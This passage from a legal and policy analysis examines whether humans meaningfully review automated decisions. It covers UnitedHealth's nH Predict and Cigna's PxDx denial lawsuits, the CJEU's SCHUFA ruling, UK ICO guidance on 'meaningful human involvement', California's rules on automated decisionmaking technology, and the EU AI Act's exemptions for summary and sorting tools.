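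| Did staff use it for prior authorisation? | Medical directors never relied on it to deny, and coordinators have not used it at all since May 2023 | Staff used it to screen requests until the summer of 2023 |
| What happens to staff who depart from it? | Supervisors look at the reasons, among many other factors | Managers discipline or dismiss them |

Both accounts say that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review a patient, though UnitedHealth says the final decision rests on their clinical judgment. At each review, the coordinator must either authorise more days or refer the case to a medical director. The estimate therefore helps determine when a patient first risks losing cover, much as the proposed priority determined when the clerk opened the tenant's email. Former staff went further, telling STAT that naviHealth directed them to time reviews so that patients could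 leave on the exact date in the report.

High reversal rates are the best-known evidence against the software, but people often misread them. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, the "90% error rate" that circulates online comes from the patients' complaint and refers to the share of appealed denials that were later reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If both figures are right, about 20 of every 10,000 denials were appealed and 18 of those were reversed. The people who appealed probably had stronger cases than those who did not, so the 90% cannot be applied to all denials. It does show that denials physicians had signed off on were often reversed when appealed.

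Patients have a better chance of getting a wrong denial corrected than people have of reopening a DBS referral that might have protected them, because patients know about the decision and have a reason to fight it. But a successful appeal may not end the dispute. A former coordinator said that after one such appeal her supervisor had her request new medical records at once, so that the review could start again. NaviHealth said that repeat denials could follow a real change in the patient's circumstances, such as the installation of a wheelchair ramp, or a disagreement with the body that decided the appeal.

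### The lawsuit against UnitedHealth

The family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who had fractured his leg and ankle, was among those who sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. His UnitedHealth plan had covered about 19 days of nursing home care, and the family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith survived. Both rest on UnitedHealth's own plan documents, which state that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make coverage decisions. The court therefore has to settle whether UnitedHealth kept its promise about who would decide, but not whether each patient needed more care.

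In January 2026, Simeon Morbey and the patients' other lawyers asked the court to make UnitedHealth hand over more documents. Their *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) cited a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. The rise coincided with the arrival of naviHealth and nH Predict, but we can't tell from it how much the software contributed. UnitedHealth says it never used nH Predict for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals, and the Senate investigators also examined other automated tools.

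Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins largely sided with the patients in March. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to produce documents on the development goals of nH Predict, including whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. UnitedHealth must also produce documents from its internal AI Review Board and records of how it has evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors since November 2017. Elkins rejected the argument that coordinators' targets were irrelevant, but she did not require UnitedHealth to disclose the software's source code, data and rules. She left for later the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage determinations, which resembles one that Europe's highest court has faced about credit scores.

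The patients argue in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that members paid premiums for a human review process they did not receive, and would have paid less had they known. On this theory, a member could have suffered a loss even if the denial was medically correct. UnitedHealth sought to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices that a regulator has approved. Elkins allowed this at a hearing on 1 September 2026 and, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026), moved the deadline for the patients' expert evidence to 14 October.

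Three days later, UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) again denied the central allegations and noted that the court had not certified a class, so the patients could not yet sue on behalf of everyone in their position. No court has ruled on whether the medical directors followed the software.

### Cigna and the 1.2-second denial

Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), compares the code for a test or procedure with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers that procedure necessary. It makes no prediction. If the diagnosis on the claim is not on that list, the claim goes to a doctor as a proposed denial.

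In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported from internal Cigna records that the company's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor had denied about 60,000 in a month. A former Cigna doctor said doctors could sign 50 denials at a time without opening any patient's file. In one case ProPublica described, Cigna refused to cover a man's test for vitamin D deficiency as medically unnecessary, and an independent reviewer later overturned the denial.

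Cigna answered that PxDx speeds up payment for common, low-cost procedures by checking their codes against its published policies. It said the check does not deny anyone care because it happens after treatment, and described PxDx as simple sorting technology rather than AI. The timing does matter, since a patient with an unexpected bill for a blood test is better off than Frances Walter was. But the bill can still be hard to pay, and it may make the patient refuse the next test.

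Whether PxDx counts as AI matters less, because a denial proposed by a lookup table is an intermediate output, like a language model's summary, and the doctor who signs it has the same chance to catch an omission. A pair of procedure and diagnosis codes leaves out most of the patient's case, including symptoms, earlier test results and the treating doctor's reason for ordering the test.

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. In March 2025, a federal judge let part of the case go ahead, including the argument that a plan promising a medical director's decision does not allow batch sign-off. On 30 October 2026, the patients asked the court to approve a class of 3 million members, arguing that a class action was the only realistic way to handle the case (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, Law360).

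### What a signature and a clock can prove

A signature on a denial proves that somebody with the right login approved it, and a timestamp shows when. If a doctor signs 50 claims with one click, the timestamps will be the same or nearly so, which is good evidence that she did not consider the claims one by one at that moment. She could have read the files earlier, though, and only a log of which files she opened would settle that.

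At an average of 1.2 seconds each, Cigna's doctors spent 100 hours on 300,000 denials. If they had spent ten minutes on some claims and no time on the rest, they could have reviewed only 600 claims, or one in 500. However they divided their time, they could have read almost none of the claims properly. The doctor who denied 60,000 claims in a month would have had 8.4 seconds for each, even working on nothing else for seven hours a day over 20 days.

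A long average review time proves much less than a short one, as with the Home Office's figures for reading asylum transcripts. An average of five minutes could mean that reviewers spent five minutes on every patient, or that they spent ten minutes on half of them and only glanced at the rest.

If every claim in a batch has the same code mismatch, the real decision is the rule applied to them, and its owner is whoever approved the list of diagnoses. Cigna's best defence of its 1.2-second reviews would be that a doctor can study the rule once and apply it to the whole batch, because going through 50 identical code pairs would add nothing. That is a reasonable way to run a billing check, but the doctor's signature then records a finding about an individual patient that nobody made.

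The UnitedHealth dispute needs evidence other than timestamps, because a medical director could spend 20 minutes on each file and still follow the estimate. An investigator could compare the dates payment ended with the dates nH Predict estimated. Patients recover at different speeds, so a cluster of denials around the estimated dates would look suspicious. It would not be conclusive, because coordinators also use the estimate to schedule reviews, and a denial can only follow a review. A stronger test would be to give medical directors a sample of old files without the estimates and count how often they reach a different decision.

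### Rules on who must decide

Tighter federal rules for Medicare Advantage took effect in January 2024. Insurers must base findings of medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, and may not use an algorithm that ignores them. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which runs Medicare, told STAT that software can help predict a length of stay but that the prediction alone cannot justify ending care. A qualified clinician must first reassess the patient. Under these rules, the medical director in Walter's case could still have mentioned the 16.6 days, but would also have needed a reason based on the condition of her shoulder.

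Several states have since passed laws for the insurers they regulate.

| Law | Who must decide | On what evidence | How officials can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025 | A licensed physician or other licensed professional competent in the clinical issue | The treating clinician's recommendation, the patient's history and the patient's individual circumstances | Regulators may inspect the software, and insurers must review its performance periodically |
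| Texas's SB 815, in force since September 2025 | A person, because an automated system may not make a denial "wholly or partly" | Existing rules on medical review | The insurance commissioner may audit the use of the system at any time |
| Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026 | A medical director, who must review each denial individually | The director's own medical judgment, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation | The state's general powers over insurers |

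California's law also bars the software from basing its determination solely on data about a group of people. An insurer using a tool like nH Predict could reply that the tool's estimate combines group data with the patient's own diagnosis, age and abilities. The separate requirement that the clinician consider the individual patient's circumstances is harder to evade, at least when the file contains notes like Walter's.

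Arizona's requirement of individual review seems to rule out signing 50 denials with one click. An insurer might still avoid the requirement by classing a refusal as a coding error, since the law covers denials that depend on medical necessity or medical judgment. The word "solely" leaves another gap, because a medical director who reads a coordinator's recommendation and one page of the notes has not relied solely on the recommendation, even if it was the wrong page.

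These laws also leave out many patients. Federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage, so none would have helped Walter, Millam or Lokken. Employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire an insurer only to process them are also largely exempt from state insurance law.

None of the three laws sets a minimum time for a review, lists the documents a clinician must open, or bans staff targets tied to a prediction. A regulator could find a case like Cigna's by asking how many denials each doctor signed per hour. To find one like UnitedHealth's, it would have to ask for the performance goals of staff who are not allowed to deny coverage. Getting those goals in the Minnesota lawsuit took a court order.

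## Data protection law: when a preparatory output counts as the decision

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that calculating a credit score could itself be the decision, even though one company had calculated the score and another had refused the loan. The Minnesota court put off the same kind of question about nH Predict.

The EU, the UK and California all give people extra rights when a computer makes an important decision about them without real human participation. An organisation can avoid the matching duties by showing that a person decides, so courts and regulators have had to work out what that person must do.

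### The SCHUFA ruling

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) is known to lawyers as SCHUFA, after a German credit agency. SCHUFA uses the past behaviour of people with similar characteristics to estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan, much as nH Predict estimates a patient's stay from those of similar patients. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court called OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her and asked it to erase some entries that she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but cited trade secrecy and would not disclose the factors behind the score or their weights. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers took the decisions.

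OQ complained to the data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse, who rejected her complaint. She then appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The court asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was already such a decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

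The CJEU said yes, because the score met all three of Article 22's conditions:

- **Decision:** The GDPR does not define the word, and the judges read it broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation.
- **Solely automated:** All sides accepted that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, which means using software to evaluate a person.
- **Significant effect:** The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer's score was too low, banks refused the loan in almost all cases.

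If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, OQ could not have got an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have owed her one because it had formally decided nothing, and the lender could not have given her one because lenders generally do not know how SCHUFA calculates a score. The judges chose the broad reading to close this gap, which companies could have used to avoid Article 22 by dividing a decision between them.

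The ruling matters to whoever produces the score because Article 22 prohibits solely automated decisions in principle. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. The CJEU left it to the Wiesbaden court to check whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring.

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the CJEU held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The law firm Pinsent Masons described the ruling as building on SCHUFA. A credit agency can give such an account by listing the factors that lowered a score, but an organisation would find it much harder to explain why a language model left one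 sentence out of a summary.

### From scores to summaries

The "almost all cases" finding has an obvious equivalent for a proposed category or priority, but not for a plain summary. A lender knows what a low score means, and a court can count how often one leads to a refusal. A summary of a complaint has no low value, and it may contain no recommendation for the reader to follow or reject.

The gap in legal protection that concerned the CJEU may also be absent here. SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, and each could refer OQ to the other. A housing association that runs its own summary tool holds the tenant's email, the summary and the clerk's decision, so it has no other company to refer her to.

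Thomas Fuchs, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, nevertheless applied the ruling to AI drafts on the day it came out. In a press release, *Effects of the Schufa judgement on AI applications* (2023), his office argued that AI systems often draft the preparatory basis for a decision, and that such a draft can itself count as the decision if it plays a decisive role. Its examples were software that sorts job applications and software that selects patients for a medical study. It added that the person who makes the final decision needs expertise and enough time to question the machine's proposal. The press release shows how one regulator meant to read the ruling, but it binds no court.

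An Austrian case about jobseekers came closer to a triage queue. Austria's Public Employment Service had built a tool called AMAS to estimate each jobseeker's chances of finding work. According to The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool*, AMAS sorted people into high, medium and low prospects, and the middle group would have received the most funding. An adviser had the final say on each person's group. The data protection authority stopped the project in August 2020, a few months before the planned national launch.

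Two weeks after SCHUFA, Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, decided an appeal in this dispute (*Ro 2021/04/0010*, 2023). It held that the adviser's final say did not settle whether Article 22 applied, since the lender in SCHUFA had the final say too. A merely formal separation between the calculation and the decision would not take the calculation outside Article 22. The employment service had instructed and trained its advisers not to adopt the result unquestioned. The court accepted that this might show that the grouping did not depend on AMAS alone, but found that AMAS could still be decisive. It sent the case back because the lower court had not established which other factors the advisers would consider, how much these would count and how the advisers were to use the result.

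The employment service both ran the tool and employed the advisers, so the Austrian judges did not think that Article 22 required two separate organisations. This weakens the argument that SCHUFA does not affect an organisation that uses its own summary tool.

The lower court ruled for the employment service on 1 September 2025. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that the judges relied on the advisers' full authority to decide and their ability to override the tool by using additional information. The higher court had found authority alone insufficient, so the argument depends largely on the additional information. The service had deleted the whole project in 2020 and did not plan to revive it. Because the national launch never took place, the judges could not check how often advisers around the country had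 departed from the tool's grouping, which would have been better evidence than the advisers' instructions.

The Verwaltungsgerichtshof has since limited who can benefit from the SCHUFA reasoning. A mail-order company looked up a man's credit score in 2019, and he later asked the credit agency to explain the logic behind it. A lower court upheld his right to an explanation because the score was a decisive factor for the agency's customers in general. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) overturned that judgment in June 2026 because the lower court had not identified a specific decision about him, and the possibility that somebody had relied on his score was not enough. The tenant would face the same difficulty. She would have to point to a particular closure or delay that depended on the summary, and she doesn't know the summary exists.

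### The UK rule since February 2026

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU. British courts may consider later CJEU rulings but need not follow them. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which took effect on 5 February 2026.

| Article of the UK GDPR | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 22A | Defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", and defines a significant decision |
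| 22B | Restricts such decisions when they use special category data, such as information about health, religion or political opinions |
| 22C | Requires safeguards: organisations must tell people about the decision, hear their representations, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the result |
| 22D | Lets ministers make regulations on what does and does not count as meaningful human involvement |

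The UK now generally permits significant automated decisions if the organisation applies the safeguards. The main exception is decisions that use special category data, which require either the person's explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a basis in contract or law.

The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM stands for automated decision-making) lists what a person should do or have, each time, for their involvement to be meaningful:

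- **Review:** They assess the decision at a point where this can have an actual impact on the outcome.
- **Influence:** They are able to affect the result.
- **Authority:** They have the discretion to alter the decision.
- **Understanding:** They have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks.
- **Evidence:** They take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

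The person must also step in before the organisation applies the decision to anyone, while they can still change it. Designing the system does not count, because the designers finish long before any particular case arrives. Typing in the data does not count either. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked cases have no human involvement. The ICO also advised organisations to record how the person took part.

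In the ICO's view, a system that only applies a simple rule that a human has set is not making an automated decision. If a shop decides which payment cards it accepts, software that rejects the others is carrying out the shop's decision. Cigna's list of approved diagnoses works in much the same way.

The guidance may still change. Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance* gives 29 May 2026 as the consultation's closing date, and two weeks later the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) still described the new text as a draft. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. The guidance will also be a basis for a statutory code of practice that the ICO plans on AI and automated decisions.

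### What the regulator found in recruitment

On the day it published the draft, the ICO also reported on how employers use automated tools to choose job applicants. It had engaged with over 30 employers, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* places the conversations between March 2025 and January 2026.

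Most of the employers believed their tools only supported decisions. They required hiring managers to look at the scores, usually on a dashboard, and to select candidates for the next stage by hand. The *Meaningful human involvement* section of the ICO's report concludes that in practice employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions. Managers facing large numbers of applications concentrated on the highest scores, and the ICO frequently saw evidence that they were unlikely to review the answers or scores of weaker candidates.

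In the ICO's case study, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green, and a manager can open every candidate's answers. She has been trained to review all the scores, but she looks mainly at the green candidates, reviews some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though a human clicked on each one.

A manager's name on an outcome does not show that she considered the application. Suppose 400 people apply, and the tool marks 40 green, 100 amber and 260 red. The manager reads all the green applications and 30 of the amber ones. She has considered 70 people, but the software records her name against 400 outcomes. An auditor who checked only the successful candidates would find careful human review in every file. SCHUFA also concerned rejections, since it rested on the Wiesbaden court's finding about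 applicants whose scores were too low. In a triage queue, the equivalent files are those that somebody closed or left at the bottom.

The ICO told employers either to make sure a person is meaningfully involved in the decision about every candidate, or to accept that the decisions are automated and apply the Article 22C safeguards. Its evidence supports the warning better than it supports any estimate of how widespread the problem is. Around 30 employers cannot represent the whole economy, and the ICO's account of the managers' behaviour includes no count. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 human resources and recruitment professionals in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely, but a company that sells background checks commissioned that survey.

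### California's definition of human involvement

California's privacy regulator has written its test into binding rules. They cover "automated decisionmaking technology", which means technology that processes personal information and replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. The technology counts as a replacement only when a business uses it without human involvement. As the National Law Review sets out, a human must do three things to qualify:

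1. understand what the output means and how to apply it to the case;
2. examine that output alongside whatever else bears on the decision;
3. hold the power to settle the matter, or to alter the result, in light of what they found.

A business that already uses such technology for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. Its duties include telling people before it uses the technology, explaining on request how it was used and, in many cases, letting them opt out. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B*, which replies to public comments, confirms that these duties apply only when the business uses the technology for a significant decision. Significant decisions are those that provide or deny financial services, housing, education, work or healthcare.

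The rules cover some simple tools that the ICO's draft would leave out. Littler, an employment law firm, noted that they may cover even an algorithm that rejects applicants who lack a certificate. It added that the rules do not apply to the technology at all if the employer involves a human to the required standard.

This creates an awkward incentive, and so does the UK rule. In the UK, if software alone takes a significant decision about the tenant, her landlord must tell her and let her respond, and she would probably mention the alarm. If a clerk was meaningfully involved, none of those safeguards applies, and she may never learn that a model summarised her email. A clerk who does just enough to pass the legal test could therefore leave her worse protected than if there were no clerk.

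### A clerk closes the tenant's complaint

In the original example the clerk passed the complaint to an officer. Suppose instead that he reads the one-sentence summary, decides that three missed appointments deserve an apology and closes the case with a standard letter. He has the authority to keep the case open and could read the email with one click, but he does neither.

| Test | If he reads only the summary | If he also reads the email |
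|---|---|---|
| CJEU in SCHUFA, as the Austrian judges applied it | Possibly automated, if the summary and proposed category settle nearly all closures | Probably human, unless clerks still follow the proposed category almost every time |
| UK Article 22A, with the ICO's draft criteria | Doubtful, because he has authority and acts in time but ignores the main evidence | Human, if he understands the tool's limitations |
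| California | Automated, because he has not analysed other relevant information | Human, if he knows how to interpret the summary |

Under all three tests, authority to change the result is not enough, and reading the email normally makes the decision a human one. The tests differ most on the clerk who thinks for himself but sees only the summary. The manager in the ICO's case study simply applied a red mark, whereas the clerk had no recommendation to apply, because the model proposed a category and a priority but not closing the case. The clerk exercised real judgment, but on incomplete facts.

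California's reviewer must analyse "any other information that is relevant to make or change the decision", which clearly includes the tenant's email. But the ICO wrote that the person should consider the "relevant data and factors on which the decision was based". The housing association could argue that the clerk based his decision on the missed appointments, that he considered all of them, and that the alarm was not a factor. The better reading is that the relevant data include the email the model worked from, because otherwise a serious omission would excuse the person who missed it. The ICO could settle the point in its final guidance by saying whether a reviewer must open the source material.

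California's test is the clearest of the three on omissions, but it would not help this tenant even if she lived there. The rules apply to businesses, so they do not cover most public bodies and non-profit landlords. Closing a complaint about appointments is also probably not a decision to deny housing.

The UK and EU rules also depend on whether the decision is significant, and the summary can distort that judgment too. If it mentions a missed appointment but omits a possible carbon monoxide leak, closing the case will look minor even though it is serious. On a related problem, the ICO sensibly advises organisations to apply the safeguards to everyone unless they can confidently tell who will be seriously affected and who won't. That advice suits a triage queue well, since nobody yet knows which cases are serious.

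The eight-day wait is more likely than the closure to count as a solely automated decision, because nobody reviewed the ranking that caused it. The clerk opened the case only after the wait, so his involvement came too late under the ICO's timing rule. The housing association could reply that a delay is not a significant decision, and for most complaints it would be right.

Neither the ICO's five criteria nor California's definition includes time for review, although Hamburg's commissioner listed it. A short review can still fail both tests. For example, a Cigna doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim cannot have considered the patient's records. A regulator would have to show that from timestamps, whereas under a rule requiring adequate time, the regulator could start with the number of cases the employer assigned.

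### Can anyone measure "strongly" or "meaningful"?

A compliance manager could fairly object that these words give her nothing to measure. The CJEU did not have to say how much reliance is too much because, as Verfassungsblog (2023) observed, it relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of lenders who draw strongly on scores. A bank that refuses nearly every applicant with a low score is covered, but the ruling leaves unclear whether a bank that refuses 70% of them is. "Meaningful" is no more precise, and the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) acknowledges evidence that organisations apply it inconsistently.

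Part of the uncertainty about "strongly" comes from translation. The case was in German, and the Wiesbaden judges asked about a score on which the lender's decision depends "maßgeblich", which is closer to "decisively" than to "strongly". The English text of the judgment also refers to a score that plays "a determining role". An output that a clerk merely finds useful has much less influence than that.

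Courts need facts more than they need a threshold. Judges have long decided whether a driver took reasonable care without using a numerical scale. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof listed the facts it wanted about AMAS. An organisation can collect much the same ones: what else the staff consider, how much weight they give it and how they use the output.

How often staff agree with an AI system is easy to measure but easy to misread. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes the ICO's earlier advice that monitoring should flag reviewers who routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs. The second condition is essential because careful reviewers of a good tool will also agree with it most of the time.

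Suppose a tool gives 1,000 complaints a low priority, and clerks close 970 of them and keep 30 open. Staff who have never seen the summaries then read all the original emails and conclude that 40 complaints should have stayed open. If the clerks' 30 are all among those 40, the clerks caught three-quarters of the complaints the tool got wrong. If only three are, they caught about one in 13 and kept the other 27 open unnecessarily. The clerks followed the tool 97% of the time in both cases, but they corrected many of its mistakes only in the first.

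Rereading 1,000 emails takes a lot of work, but a random sample of 200 would contain about eight of the 40 complaints. That is enough to distinguish clerks who catch three-quarters of such cases from clerks who catch almost none, but not from clerks who catch half. An organisation could improve the estimate by repeating the sampling every few months.

This doesn't produce a legal threshold, so an organisation whose clerks catch half the cases still can't be certain whether it passes. Ministers could use Article 22D to settle common arrangements in advance. Otherwise the organisation bears most of the uncertainty, since the GDPR requires it to be able to demonstrate compliance. In the UK, a landlord in doubt can often take the ICO's second option, which is to treat its closures as automated and give everyone the safeguards. A GP practice that uses AI summaries to make significant decisions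 about patients has much less room to do this, because the summaries contain health data and Article 22B applies.

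## The EU AI Act: preparatory tasks and named overseers

Courts applying data protection law work out who took a decision about a particular person. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, instead requires a tool's maker to classify it before anyone uses it on a case. If the tool is "high-risk", the maker must design it for human oversight and the organisation using it must choose people to oversee it. A tool that only prepares for a decision can be exempt from both requirements.

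The Act calls the maker of an AI system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. A public body that builds its own tool is both. The Act covers providers that sell in the EU, wherever they have their offices (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Act does not bind the DBS or the Home Office in their own work, but an EU country's asylum authority would have to classify a summary tool like the Home Office's.

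### What makes a system high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do, or because of the use its provider intends. Annex III of the Act lists these uses under eight areas, including employment, essential services, migration and the courts. The list includes ranking applicants for social housing but does not appear to include summarising repair complaints, so a tool that left the tenant's carbon monoxide alarm out of its summary would probably fall outside the high-risk rules.

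Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), adding a human does not take a system off the high-risk list, because classification depends only on the system's intended use. In the UK, by contrast, a decision falls outside the rules on automated decisions if a clerk is meaningfully involved in making it.

### The four exemptions

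Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a listed system that meets at least one of four conditions. The examples come from the Commission's draft.

| Condition | Example of an exempt tool |
|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | Sorts school applications by the grade applied for |
| It improves the result of finished human work | Corrects the grammar of an asylum decision after an official has settled it |
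| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a finished assessment without proper human review | Compares completed benefit decisions to find inconsistent ones |
| It performs a preparatory task for an assessment | Gives a benefits official references to the relevant law and guidelines |

The exemption exists for systems that do not "materially influence" the outcome of a decision. The Act's explanatory recitals define such a system as one that does not affect the substance, and therefore the outcome, of the decision. The European Commission wants providers to interpret the four conditions for exemption narrowly and in light of the exemption's purpose. It does not treat material influence as a separate test that a provider must pass after meeting one of the conditions. It also accepts that an exempt system may still carry some risk.

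A system that profiles people, as SCHUFA's credit scoring does, cannot use the exemption. Profiling includes evaluating someone's health, so software that estimates how long a particular patient will need care would be profiling that patient. Sorting people by age alone is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve a prediction or a judgment about them.

The Commission published its draft guidelines on high-risk AI classification on 19 May 2026, after missing a February deadline (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, 2026). Comments were due by 23 June (Digital Watch, *EU publishes draft guidance on high-risk AI classification under AI Act*, 2026). The Commission appears not to have finalised the text by early December. The final version will not bind the courts, and only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the law firm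 Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow the Commission's approach.

### Summaries

The European Commission exempts several kinds of summarising tool. One summarises medical reports for an official who will grant or refuse healthcare benefits. It is exempt because it only summarises and the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. Another transcribes and summarises a conversation between an official and a benefits applicant. It is exempt as long as the official was present, can check the summary and does not treat it as decisive.

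Asylum interviews are a third example. A tool may produce "neutral summaries for the file" if it does not advise on next steps or suggest outcomes. It loses the exemption if it adds something the applicant did not say, assesses the applicant's credibility or connects the account to the legal rules. The draft does not mention omissions here, though a summary that described the seizure of a man's farm but left out his work for a banned party could harm him more than an awkward comment on his credibility.

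The Commission is stricter about omissions in its examples of filing systems. A tool that organises an asylum file into folders is exempt only if it does not rank the documents by importance or omit any of them. A tool that scans visa files must not hide documents or label material as "less useful". A summary also omits material, since it has to leave out most of the sentences. The draft does not explain why hiding a page from an official counts as influence when leaving its contents out of a summary can count as preparation. One possible reason is that the official can still open the full transcript, but this helps only if someone opens it.

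The draft also treats summaries for judges more strictly than summaries for asylum officials. A tool that only transcribes a court hearing falls outside the high-risk list, but the European Commission warns that this could change if the software also summarised the transcript or selected the key arguments. The Commission does not explain why selecting the key points of a hearing could influence a judge more than selecting the key points of an interview could influence an asylum official, who usually has less time to read.

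### Sorting and drafting

Sorting tools are exempt when their categories describe a case without judging it. A court may use software to label new claims as contract or inheritance cases. If the software also recommends whether to admit a claim, the exemption no longer applies, even if court staff later review the recommendation. A tool that only determines which office should handle a benefits application is not on the high-risk list, so it needs no exemption.

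Under the European Commission's draft, a tool that puts cases in order can be high-risk, because a place in a queue can matter as much as a formal decision. The draft classifies as high-risk a tool that prioritises applications for unemployment support, since the order affects when people get their money. It also classifies as high-risk software that listens to emergency calls waiting in a queue and alerts a call-taker to those that seem life-threatening, even though the call-taker decides which call to answer first.

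The treatment of a drafting tool depends mainly on whether a person has already reached a decision. Software that polishes a manager's finished promotion report is exempt, provided it does not change the ratings or conclusions. Software that reads the facts of a case and drafts a judgment is high-risk, as is software that drafts decisions on small claims. The Commission also exempts a tool that compares a judge's own draft with the case file and points out factual questions the judge has not addressed, so long as it does not suggest the answers.

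That last tool looks for omissions in the human's work after the human has formed a view, the same order the Colorado caseworkers followed. The law would therefore regulate this design least, and it also seems safer.

### A component inside a larger workflow

A provider might try to avoid the rules by splitting one tool into modules too minor to be covered individually. The European Commission would assess the modules together if their combined output materially influences a decision about a person. It treats AI agents, systems that carry out linked actions, the same way when those actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

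One example in the draft is a system for judges who handle many similar claims. It extracts facts from each claim, groups similar cases, finds patterns of reasoning in earlier decisions, and suggests text for the judgment. The fact-extracting module could be exempt as a preparatory task if a court used it alone, but it is high-risk as part of the full system.

A module stays exempt only if it is "genuinely separable" and does not structure or feed outputs that materially influence the examination of a case. Suppose a benefits office buys a summary tool from one company and a scoring tool from another, then feeds the summaries into the scoring tool. The summary tool now contributes to people's scores, so its exemption looks doubtful. The company that sold it may not know this, because the office connected the two tools.

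The Act partly covers this problem. An organisation that changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk can take on the provider's duties. The office would therefore need someone who understands that connecting two products may have changed its legal role.

### The provider's own assessment

The provider decides whether its system is exempt, which the law firm Freshfields describes as a power to "self-declare" that a system is not high-risk. Article 6(4) requires the provider to document its assessment before it sells the system or puts it into use, and an authority can ask to see it.

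According to the European Commission's draft, the document should describe the system's intended purpose, explain why the system would otherwise be high-risk, identify the condition that exempts it and explain why it does not involve profiling. The draft, which predates the July 2026 amendments to the Act, also describes a duty to register the exempt system in an EU database. The Commission encourages deployers to check the database before they buy a system.

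This record shows who claimed the exemption and on what grounds. It does not have to include how often the tool omits important facts, how the provider tested it or whether officials open the source material, so a provider could fully document its reasoning without knowing how often the tool fails.

National market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, can evaluate a system, order changes and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. The European Commission would treat a system as high-risk if its advertising promoted high-risk uses, even if its terms of service excluded them.

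### Who oversees a high-risk system

If a provider validly claims the exemption, the Act's high-risk duties, including two that directly concern who owns a decision, do not apply to the provider or the deployer.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output in a particular case. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions particularly for systems that supply information or recommendations for human decisions.

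Awareness of automation bias may not change much, since training about it did not reduce errors of omission in Skitka's experiments. A provider's warning banner might satisfy a lenient inspector without helping anyone find a missing fact. Software could do more by marking every page the summary did not draw on, so the reader knows where an omission might be.

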